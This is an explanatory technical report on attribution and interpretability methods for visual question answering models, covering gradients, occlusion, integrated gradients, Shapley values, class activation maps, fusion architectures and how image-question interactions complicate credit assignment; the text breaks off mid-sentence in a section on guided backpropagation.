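# Explaining the decisions of joint-embedding vision-language models, and the limits of attribution

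## The task, the models and what an explanation should do

Joint-embedding vision-language models are neural networks that turn an image and a piece of text into vectors (lists of numbers) and reach a decision by combining or comparing them. They are used for visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a question in words about a given image. The network computes its answer from thousands or millions of numbers, so nobody can read the reasons for it directly from the network. Attribution methods are meant to recover those reasons by assigning shares of the model's output to parts of its input. A user sees these shares as a score on each word of the question or as a coloured overlay on the image, called a heatmap or saliency map. Such an overlay is easy to produce, but it is much harder to know whether it reflects the computation or only looks right to a person, and this has remained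 true through every change in how the models bring image and text together.

### A question about a picture

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task its usual form. They collected three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and asked ten people to answer each question. Typical questions are "How many bikes are there?" and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?". A model's answer counts as fully correct if at least three of the ten people gave it. Nearly nine in ten human answers about the photographs are a single word, so a model can do well by choosing from a fixed list.

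A model might be given a photograph of some bananas on a kitchen table and asked, "What color is the banana?" A working model answers "yellow", but Agrawal and colleagues used this question to point out that "yellow" is a good guess even without seeing the photograph. A regularity in the data that lets a model guess the answer from the question alone is called a language prior. Two models could therefore give the same correct answer, one using the yellow pixels and the other using the word "banana". An explanation should distinguish between them, because the answer alone does not.

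Any such model starts by computing an embedding of each input, which is a vector that represents it, using a part of the network called an encoder. Training adjusts the encoder until inputs that matter to the task in similar ways get similar vectors. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues built represents the photograph as 4,096 numbers, taken from the last hidden layer of an image classifier called VGGNet. An LSTM, a network that carries a running state along a sequence, processes the question word by word and turns it into 2,048 numbers. A single number in either vector seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so most explanations trace the decision back to the words and image regions that produced the embeddings.

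### Three families of model

A fused-embedding model merges the two vectors into one and feeds the result to an answer classifier. In the 2015 model, further layers convert each vector to 1,024 numbers, the network multiplies the two vectors element by element, and a classifier turns the product into one number for each of the 1,000 most frequent answers. *Visual question answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the same sequence (image encoder, question encoder, fusion, answer decoder) as the general plan of a VQA system. The number the model computes for each answer is called the answer score, or logit, and a final step turns all the scores into probabilities. The distinction between scores and probabilities matters for attribution because probabilities have to add up to one, so the probability of "yellow" can fall merely because the score for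 "green" rose.

A dual encoder uses one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors with the same number of entries. The model never merges the two vectors. It outputs either their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) or their cosine, which is the dot product after both vectors are scaled to length one. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. To answer a question about a banana's color with CLIP, one can write the candidate answers as sentences, such as "the banana is yellow" and "the banana is green", and choose the sentence whose vector scores highest with the image vector.

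A generative vision-language model is a language model that receives image features as extra tokens (the word-sized units a language model operates on) and writes its answer word by word. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a simple example. A small added layer converts the output of a CLIP image encoder into tokens. The language model then processes these tokens, followed by those of the question, as if they were all text.

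This report focuses on fused-embedding models and dual encoders because, in their basic form, image and text meet at a definite point and the output is a single number per candidate answer. Generative models are included for comparison. The families overlap: Huynh and colleagues note that VQA systems increasingly take their image encoders from CLIP and its relatives, so an explanation of a dual encoder may be relevant to a generative model that uses its image encoder.

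### Splitting a score into shares

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. The baseline is an "empty" input, such as a black image or a blank question. They require one because people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. An attribution that gives one number to each word or image region in this way is a first-order attribution.

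The method that takes the least compute is the gradient, which measures how fast the answer score changes when one pixel value, or one entry of a word's vector, changes by a tiny amount with everything else fixed. In a linear model, an input contributes exactly its weight times its value, so multiplying the gradient by the input value is a natural first try for a deep network. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails using a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is the only thing that could have moved the output from 0 to 1. The same may happen with the banana photograph if the score for "yellow" has levelled off, because making the pixels slightly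 less yellow would then not change the score.

Occlusion makes a larger change to the image. It covers a region, runs the model again, and takes the drop in the answer score as the importance of that region. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) mentions covering a region by setting its pixels to zero, blurring it, or adding noise. Its own method covers random combinations of regions by multiplying the image by many random masks. It records the score for each mask and rates a pixel by the average score over the masks that leave it visible. Both methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. If the photograph shows two bananas, covering one region at a time always leaves one banana visible, so the score may not move and both are rated unimportant. Covering random combinations partly fixes this problem.

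Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, keeps the gradient but collects it along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The share of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With a black image as $x'$, the path is a fade from black to the full photograph, and $\alpha$ is the position along the fade. The integral averages the gradient over the fade, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the distance the input travelled. In the one-input network above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the share is 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds generally:

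$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus to the path, and requires only that the network be differentiable almost everywhere. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. They advise users to check that the shares add up, and to take more steps if they do not.

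Completeness means that the shares add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so they depend on the baseline $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or all-zero word vectors for text. With two inputs, one must also choose whether to blank one or both. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied integrated gradients to a VQA model and questions such as "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Their baseline kept the image and blanked only the question, so the shares measure what the words added given that image. They left out every case in which the model's top answer was the same for the blank question, because the shares are uninformative there. Blanking the image as well would have changed the total being divided. A black baseline also gives no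 share to pixels that are already black, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the black pixels of a cat get no credit even when the question is about the cat.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies certain axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then re-established uniqueness with four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within some class of methods. These results establish how to divide a total once a baseline is chosen, but not which baseline to choose.

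The Shapley value comes from the theory of sharing out costs and gains within a group. An input's Shapley value is how much the score changes when the real input replaces its baseline, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be put in one at a time. For example, suppose the inputs are the word "banana" and the image region that contains the fruit, and the score for "yellow" is 1 when both are blank, 3 with the word alone, 4 with the region alone and 6 with both. The word adds 2 whether it goes in first (from 1 to 3) or second (from 4 to 6), and the region adds 3 in either order (from 1 to 4, or from 3 to 6). The averages are therefore 2 for the word and 3 for the region, and they sum to 5, the total change from 1 to 6.

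This score is additive, so each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. It therefore has no cross-modal interaction, which is the part of an output that depends on image and text together and cannot be written as an image part plus a text part. All four methods give the same shares in the additive case when a blank input is coded as 0 and a present one as 1. The right-hand column of the table shows their results for an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$.

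| Method | Additive score: word, region | $\min(x_1, x_2)$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | 2, 3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The output in the right-hand column is only 1, but the occlusion scores add up to 2, because removing either input reduces the output to 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller input along the entire path. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between their result and the Shapley result is "somewhat subjective", and an objective basis for choosing is hard to see. A worse problem is that the Shapley value also gives one half each to two inputs that independently contribute one half apiece, so the shares alone are not enough to distinguish the two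 cases.

The other drawback of the Shapley value is the amount of computation it needs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. These can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and each order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Practical versions sample a few orders and group pixels into regions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Since the methods disagree as soon as inputs interact, we need a standard for choosing between them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,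 together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also describe an imaginary heatmap over text that is useful but entirely unfaithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would do better work with this heatmap than without it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So a user study in which heatmaps improve people's decisions is not evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

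The banana example shows both mismatches. If a model's score for "yellow" depends only on the question, a heatmap that highlights the fruit is plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that leaves the whole photograph blank and puts all the weight on the word "banana" is faithful, but many viewers would think the method was faulty. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about image classification. If a classifier labels a picture "car" because of the road, a correct heatmap marks the road, but an evaluation against a human-drawn box around the car penalises it.

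Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human labels of the correct evidence cannot measure it either, since an explanation has to work for the model's wrong answers too. This rules out the pointing game as a measure of faithfulness, because it counts a hit when the hottest point of a heatmap lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object.

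Heatmaps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They report that researchers take it for granted, but they decline to endorse it. Independence is a strong assumption for a model built to relate a question to an image.

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical attributions to any two networks with identical outputs on every input, however different their internals. This is sensible for finding out which inputs the output depends on, but an attribution that meets the requirement cannot reflect differences in how two such networks compute their outputs. There would be no such differences if models with the same predictions used the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this premise and again present it as an assumption.

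We can't expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies the model and so loses information, and for some inputs it will be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness, perhaps by task or by region of the input space, instead of judging a method simply faithful or unfaithful. This seems right, and it makes a single counterexample weaker evidence against a method.

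### Deletion and insertion tests

If people cannot judge a heatmap, it has to be tested on the model itself. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests. The deletion test removes pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good heatmap makes the probability drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests can also be applied to questions, with words in place of pixels. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) define them for image and text in generative models, using a blurred or zeroed image and masked words as the empty inputs. They found, however, that deleting image regions is misleading when the text is enough to answer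 the question.

In these tests, the score may drop just because a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern in 2017. They could think of no empirical test that would distinguish between an artefact of the masking, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the opposite error, where masking adds evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. Their insertion and deletion tests represent missing pixels differently. Insertion starts from a blurred canvas to avoid this error, while deletion uses constant values because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

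*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays near it at first, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from it. It also finds that insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, which is why the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues scores well on that test. The paper's own method does best under deletion, so the paper has some interest in preferring it. Still, if the ranking of methods depends on the test, a good score on one test is weak evidence for a method.

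The same worry applies to the attribution methods themselves. Occlusion and the Shapley value also run the model on partly blank inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such inputs cause artefacts in the Shapley shares. If an occlusion heatmap and a deletion test both paint regions grey, they could agree because they share the same error. A good deletion score is more persuasive if it stays good when the pixels are removed in a different way.

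### What a user might want to know

Someone who asks why the model answered "yellow" may only want to know which inputs mattered. First-order attribution suits that request, within the limits above. Or they may want to know whether the inputs mattered together, for instance whether the yellow patch counted only because the question contained the word "color". A first-order attribution can hide this, as the equal shares in the table show, and Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method does not address interactions between inputs. A pair attribution, which gives a number to each combination of a word and an image region, suits this second request better.

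A person may also want to know what would have changed the answer. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built a model that returns, along with its answer, a similar image for which it predicts a different answer to the same question. The training data came from people who saw 24 photographs resembling the original and had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For 22% of the questions, these people reported that none of the 24 qualified. One hard case Goyal and colleagues give is "What color is the banana?", which required finding a banana that was not yellow.

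## 2015–2017: adding and multiplying image and question embeddings

In most VQA models from these years, the image vector comes from a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the photograph. These are fused-embedding models, so a classifier picks the answer from a fixed list of frequent answers. The 1,000 answers that Agrawal and colleagues used cover 82.67% of the answers in their training and validation data, and their model can never give the others. They also left the image network unchanged and trained only the other parts of the model. Much of the period's research was on how to merge the image and question vectors, which also determines how far anyone can divide an answer score between the image and the question.

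### Adding: a score that splits exactly

In *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015) combined the image and question vectors by concatenating them (placing one after the other). Their model, iBOWIMG, treats the question as a bag of words, ignoring word order. It learns a vector for each of the 5,746 words in its dictionary, and the question vector is the sum of the vectors for the question's words. The image vector comes from GoogLeNet, an image network. A single linear layer then uses the concatenated vector to compute a score for each of 5,216 answers.

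Concatenation followed by a linear layer amounts to addition. Some of the layer's weights, $M_w$, multiply only the question vector $x_w$, and the others, $M_v$, multiply only the image vector $x_v$. The answer scores are therefore

$$r = M_w x_w + M_v x_v .$$

Every answer score is exactly the sum of a word part and an image part. Since the question vector is itself a sum of word vectors, the word part splits further into one number per word. Zhou and colleagues found, for example, that "doing" was an informative word for the answer "texting", and "eating" for "hot dog".

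This split is exact, and all four attribution methods in the previous section's table would return it if the baseline were a zero vector for both the image and the question. GoogLeNet would probably turn a black photograph into a nonzero vector, and using that vector as the image baseline would shift the image part of each answer by a fixed amount.

The simpler design lost little accuracy compared with other models at the time. iBOWIMG answered 55.9% of the test questions correctly, against 54.1% for a model by Agrawal and colleagues that encodes the question with an LSTM and multiplies the image and question vectors. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, only a network called DPPnet clearly outperformed iBOWIMG, with 57.4%.

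In one example, the model receives a photograph and the question "what are they doing". It answers "playing baseball" with a score of 10.67, of which 2.01 comes from the image and 8.66 from the words. Although the words supply 81% of the score, the image settles the choice between this answer and "playing wii". With the word parts alone, "playing wii" would have won with 10.62, which is 1.96 points more than "playing baseball". Since "playing baseball" won in the full model, the image part of "playing wii" must be below 0.05, so the image favours "playing baseball" by more than 1.96 points.

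The result of the comparison can also depend on which rival the winning answer is compared with. Zhou and colleagues give the parts for another example, with the question "what are people doing". The bounds in the last row hold because "playing wii" was not in the top three.

| Answer | Image part | Word part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying kites | 1.64 | 11.22 | 12.86 |
| playing baseball | 3.18 | 9.20 | 12.38 |
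| playing frisbee | 1.72 | 10.24 | 11.96 |
| playing wii | at most 0.47 | 11.49 | at most 11.96 |

The model scores "flying kites" above "playing baseball" because of the words, although the image parts of the score are higher for baseball. It scores "flying kites" above "playing wii" because of the image, although the word parts are higher for wii. So even when a model's arithmetic is fully visible, whether the image or the question produced an answer depends on which alternative it is compared with.

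Another problem with percentages of a score is that they can change even when the model's predictions do not. Adding 10 to the word part of every answer's score leaves the differences between answers, the probabilities and the chosen answer the same. But the words now supply 18.66 of the 20.67 points for "playing baseball", or 90% instead of 81%. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their examples that the question words usually dominate. They may well be right, since models that receive only the question already get nearly half the answers right, but a large word share is poor evidence for that conclusion.

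### Class activation mapping

The image part is still one number for the whole photograph. To spread it over regions, Zhou and colleagues used class activation mapping, a method that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had developed for image classifiers. The last convolutional layer of such a classifier consists of many units. Each unit responds to some visual pattern and outputs a grid of numbers, with $f_k(p)$ as the response of unit $k$ at grid position $p$. Global average pooling then reduces each grid to a single number, its average. A linear layer multiplies these averages by weights $w_k^c$ and adds them up to get the score $S_c$ of class $c$. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, one can swap the order of the two sums:

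$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_p f_k(p) = \sum_p M_c(p), \qquad \text{where } M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p).$$

The heatmap is $M_c$. Suppose at some position a unit for yellow patches has the value 3 and the weight 2, while a unit for leaves has the value 1 and the weight −1. That position contributes $2\cdot 3 - 1\cdot 1 = 5$ points to the score. The contributions of all positions add up exactly to the class score because everything after the grid is linear. A constant term in the linear layer would not belong to any position, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues set it to zero.

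Many networks of the time had further non-linear layers after the last grid, so the swap does not work for them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues replaced these layers with pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks. For VGGnet, this raised the classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. The heatmap is then an exact account of the altered network, but not of the original network that someone wanted to explain.

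The map is also exact only at the resolution of the grid. In Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' altered GoogLeNet, the grid has 14 by 14 positions, and they enlarge the map to the size of the photograph to get an overlay. Each position responds to a sizeable patch of the image, so a hot spot on the overlay does not mean that the pixels beneath it produced the response. They tested the maps by drawing a box around the hottest area and comparing it with boxes that people had drawn around the object. The error was 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained on such boxes. This is a strong result for finding objects, but it measures agreement with people, so the case for the map's faithfulness still depends on the algebra.

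In iBOWIMG, the values in the map for an answer add up to the image's part of the answer's score. For "playing baseball", the map spreads 2.01 points over the photograph, and the other 8.66 points, which come from the question, are not shown. When software scales a heatmap's colours to the map's highest value, as it often does, the overlay would look just as vivid if the image had contributed a tenth as much.

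The image part $M_v x_v$ does not contain the question vector, so for a given photograph, each answer's image part is the same whatever the question. In a demonstration by Zhou and colleagues, the answers with the highest image parts for the photograph with the kites are "baseball" (4.74), "batting" (4.44) and "glove" (4.12). When the question changes to "where is the place", the list and the numbers stay the same, although the model's answer changes to "field". The heatmap for each answer is also fixed, so changing the question changes the heatmap users see only if it changes the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues remark that their heatmaps resemble those of models with attention, a mechanism that weights image regions according to the question. The resemblance cannot reflect a shared mechanism, because iBOWIMG does not use the question to weight regions.

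### Why researchers multiplied

A fixed image part is a handicap for answering questions too, as a short argument (again the text's own) shows. Take one photograph that contains only a dog and another that contains only a cat, and ask of each "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?". Call the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" the margin. In an additive model the margin is a question part plus an image part, $a(\text{question}) + b(\text{photo})$. It has to be positive when question and photograph match and negative when they do not. But the two matching margins add up to

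$$a(\text{dog}) + a(\text{cat}) + b(\text{dog}) + b(\text{cat}),$$

and the two mismatched margins add up to the same number, which cannot be both positive and negative. So no additive model gets all four answers right, however good its encoders are.

Multiplying the embeddings removes this obstacle. Suppose the question vectors are $(1,0)$ for the dog question and $(0,1)$ for the cat question, and the photograph vectors are $(1,-1)$ for the dog and $(-1,1)$ for the cat. If the model multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products, the margin is $+1$ for both matching pairs and $-1$ for both mismatched ones. The question vector weights the entries of the image vector and so determines which of them count.

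The best model of Agrawal and colleagues combines its image and question vectors with this elementwise product. Jiasen Lu and colleagues released its code in 2015. The model scored 58.2% on the same test where iBOWIMG scored 55.9%, but the two models also differ in their encoders and classifiers, so the gap does not isolate the effect of multiplying.

Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, ran a cleaner comparison by keeping the encoders and changing only the merging step. Adding the vectors gave 56.50%, concatenating them 57.49%, and multiplying them elementwise 58.57%. They suspected that even the elementwise product was too limited, because it multiplies the fifth entry of one vector only with the fifth entry of the other. The outer product multiplies every entry of one with every entry of the other,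 and a linear layer on top of it is a bilinear model:

$$f_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} w_{ijk}\, x_j\, y_k .$$

With 2,048 entries per vector and 3,000 answers, this needs about 12.5 billion weights, far more than they could train.

Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) compresses the outer product into 16,000 numbers. Before training, the method assigns each entry of a vector a random slot and a random sign, which stay fixed. It multiplies each entry by its sign and adds the result to its slot, which produces a compressed vector called a count sketch. The sketch of the outer product equals the convolution of the two vectors' sketches, and a fast Fourier transform computes this convolution without forming the outer product. MCB reached 59.83% accuracy, and 62.50% with an attention step that also used MCB to weight image positions by the question.

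To test whether MCB did better merely because it was larger, Fukui and colleagues added layers after concatenation until that model had about 46 million parameters, against 48 million for MCB. It reached only 57.10%. With just one added layer, it reached 58.40%, close to the elementwise product's score. A non-linear layer after concatenation can also make image and question interact, so a model that concatenates is additive only if everything afterwards is linear.

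The compression makes the model harder to explain. The outer product has about 4.2 million entries, so each of the 16,000 slots mixes some 260 unrelated products with random signs, and no single slot has a meaning that a person could identify.

Kim, On and colleagues (2016), in *Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling*, went back to the elementwise product and showed that it is already a bilinear model with restricted weights. Their form, known as MLB, is

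$$f = P^{\top}(U^{\top}x \circ V^{\top}y) + b,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that convert the two input vectors, $\circ$ is the elementwise product, and $P$ turns the result into scores. (In practice they also apply a squashing function, tanh, before multiplying.) With attention, their model reached 65.08% with 51.9 million parameters, while the MCB model with attention had reached 64.2% with 69.2 million.

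Kim and colleagues also noted that if the converted vectors have constant terms, multiplying out the brackets brings back separate image and question terms. In one dimension, $(q+1)(v+2) = qv + 2q + v + 2$, so a model that multiplies may still contain an additive part. They further noted that in an elementwise product, the gradient for each input depends directly on the other input, which could make training difficult. This dependence also means that a gradient heatmap over the image can change when only the question changes, whereas in iBOWIMG the heatmap for a given answer stays the same.

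Ben-younes, Cadene and colleagues (2017), in *MUTAN*, then grouped these designs into one family. A MUTAN model shortens each vector with a learned matrix, combines the shortened vectors using a small learned table of weights for pairs of entries, and converts the result into answer scores. The model is MLB if the table lets each entry interact only with its counterpart, and MCB if the table is set randomly before training. Ben-younes and colleagues trained all these models on the same image and question features, without attention.

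| Merging step | Parameters (millions) | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 8.9 | 79.25 | 36.18 | 46.69 | 58.91 |
| MCB | 32 | 80.81 | 35.91 | 46.43 | 59.40 |
| MLB | 7.7 | 82.02 | 36.61 | 46.65 | 60.08 |
| MUTAN | 4.9 | 81.45 | 37.32 | 47.17 | 60.17 |

The concatenation model has about as many parameters as one linear layer from the two vectors to its 2,000 answers would need. If it is such a layer, the model is additive in its embeddings, and the best product model beats it by only 1.26 points. For MCB and MLB, nearly all of the gain is on yes/no questions, which fits the dog and cat argument, though the table does not establish the cause. The small margin is also a reason not to infer from the architecture that image and question interact, since a model that can multiply may still get most of its answers from parts that only add. Researchers later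 measured how much of a trained model's output an additive model can reproduce.

Ben-younes and colleagues describe their model in terms of logic gates. Each number that it passes to the classifier is a sum of products, and each product is large when the question resembles one learned pattern and the image resembles another. They treat each product as an AND gate and the sum as an OR over those gates. To test whether the gates had specialised, they trained a model with 20 of them, switched off all but one, and measured accuracy by question type. Almost any single gate did nearly as well as the whole model on "Is there" questions, but every gate did much worse alone on "What is the man" questions. Gate 16 did well on "what room is" and poorly on "what sport is", and gate 17 did the reverse. This is better evidence of specialisation than a picture would be, because they intervened on the model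 itself. The AND and OR descriptions are only approximate, however. Two negative factors give a positive product, so a "gate" can also give a large output when neither pattern is present. The terms of the sum can also cancel, which cannot happen in an OR.

### Who gets the credit for a product

Multiplication creates a problem for attribution methods that addition does not. To illustrate, a product model can be reduced to one number for the question, $q$, and one for the image, $v$, with the answer score $f = qv$. If $q = 2$ and $v = 3$, and both have a baseline of zero, the method must divide a score of 6 between the question and the image.

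Setting the question to zero while keeping the image drops the score from 6 to 0, so the question gets 6. Setting the image to zero while keeping the question gives the image 6 as well. The two shares add up to 12, twice the score. Gradient times input gives the same result, since the gradient for $q$ is $v = 3$ and the gradient for $v$ is $q = 2$, so both products are 6. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) applied the one-at-a-time procedure to the product model of 2015, dropping question words while keeping the whole photograph, and covering cells of the photograph while keeping the whole question. Each resulting map correctly records what happens when that input changes alone, but adding the maps together, or reading their relative sizes as the shares of question and image, would be a mistake.

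Integrated gradients moves both inputs from the baseline together. At the fraction $\alpha$ of the way, they are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_q = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3 .$$

The Shapley value also gives 3 and 3, because the first input added contributes nothing, the second contributes 6, and each input comes second in half of the orders. The shares now add up to the score, but they are equal because the method treats the inputs symmetrically. A path that first raises $q$ to 2 and then raises $v$ to 3 would give all 6 points to the image, and the reverse path would give all 6 to the question. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path on grounds of symmetry, proving that it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role in the network and have the same values and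 baselines. This is a reasonable rule for dividing the score, but it doesn't show which input was responsible for it, because neither input adds anything to $qv$ without the other.

The agreement between integrated gradients and the Shapley value also depends on the form of this product. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 20, of which the product term $x_1x_2^2$ supplies 18. Gradient times input gives 20 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$, because it counts the product term three times. Integrated gradients gives 8 and 12, while the Shapley value gives 11 and 9, so the two methods disagree about which input mattered more.

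The Shapley value and integrated gradients disagree because the Shapley value splits a product evenly among its variables, while integrated gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) defends the second rule with $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, where integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to $x_1$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call an even split naive, and it does look odd in this example. But the exponents depend on how one writes the input. If $u$ stands for $x_2^2$, the term $x_1x_2^2$ becomes $x_1u$, and integrated gradients now splits it evenly, although the output is the same for every input. In a VQA model, the image vector is a complicated function of the pixels, so the image's total share can depend on whether one applies integrated gradients to the vectors or to the pixels.

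*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) generalises the point by rewriting many attribution methods, including these, as different rules for dividing interaction effects among individual inputs. The alternative is to assign each interaction effect to the group of inputs that produces it. When $f = qv = 6$, one can give 0 to the question alone, 0 to the image alone and 6 to the pair, which gives the correct total without a rule for splitting it.

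### The pair difference

To find the part that belongs to the pair in any model, one needs four runs. Write 1 when an input is present and 0 when its baseline replaces it, with the question in the first place and the image in the second. The pair difference is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

It measures how much more the image adds when the question is present than when it is blank. For $qv$ it is $6 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 6$. It also removes additive terms, so for $(q+1)(v+2)$ at the same values it is still $15 - 6 - 5 + 2 = 6$. The three models in the next table, also constructed for this report, all output 0 when both inputs are blank and 1 when both are present.

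| Model | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Shapley values | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, half a point each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| AND: needs both inputs | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |
| OR: either input is enough | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, but the sign of the pair difference distinguishes the three models. A model in which the yellow patch counts only if the question asks about color behaves like the AND row. The OR row resembles a language prior that happens to agree with the photograph, so that either the word "banana" or the pixels are enough to produce "yellow". Covering either input alone then leaves the output at 1, and one-at-a-time occlusion gives both inputs a score of 0. In general, the sum of the two occlusion scores equals the total change in the output plus the pair difference. This sum is 2 for AND, 0 for OR and the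 correct total of 1 for the additive model.

The pair difference also depends on the choice of baseline. For $f = qv$ with baselines $q'$ and $v'$, it equals $(q - q')(v - v')$. When $q = 2$ and $v = 3$, setting both baselines to 0 gives the pair 6 points. Setting both to 1 gives the pair 2 points, the question alone 1 and the image alone 2.

The pair difference also depends on whether one measures scores or probabilities. For example, an additive model with only two answers, "yes" and "no", might have a margin for "yes" of −4 when both inputs are blank, with each input adding 3. The pair difference of the margin is zero. But the probability of "yes" is about 0.02 with both inputs blank, 0.27 with one present and 0.88 with both, which gives a pair difference of about 0.36. Converting scores to probabilities has created an apparent AND in a model that only adds. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues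 recorded changes in probability, so an interaction inferred from such measurements could come partly from this conversion.

With many words and regions, the pair difference for one word and one region depends on which other inputs are present during the four runs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes the standard remedy, a weighted average over the possible sets of other inputs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) chooses the average so that the scores add up to the whole change in the output. But a model may also contain terms that depend on two words and a region together, such as "left", "dog" and the patch showing the dog. If no score covers more than two inputs, a rule has to divide such a term among pairs, which is arbitrary in the same way as dividing $qv$ between $q$ and $v$. This problem doesn't arise when the output is a sum of products of one text term and one image term, as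 in the dot product of a dual encoder whose two vectors are sums over words and regions.

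## 2016–2018: the first importance maps and how they were checked

In 2016, researchers began to draw heatmaps for VQA models that multiply their image and question vectors. Unlike the image part of iBOWIMG's score, the score of such a model can't be split exactly over image regions, so its heatmaps have to be checked another way. Researchers first compared the highlighted regions with the regions that people look at when they answer the same question. Within two years, tests on the networks themselves had cast doubt on guided backpropagation, the method that had agreed best with people.

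### Guided backpropagation and occlusion

In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal and colleagues studied the elementwise-product model of 2015. They used occlusion and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, to measure how much the probability of the model's own answer depends on each pixel and each word.

Backpropagation computes a gradient by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Guided backpropagation changes what happens at each ReLU. Let $h^l$ be the input to the ReLU and $G^{l+1}$ the gradient that arrives from the layer above. The gradient $G^l$ that goes on to the layer below is

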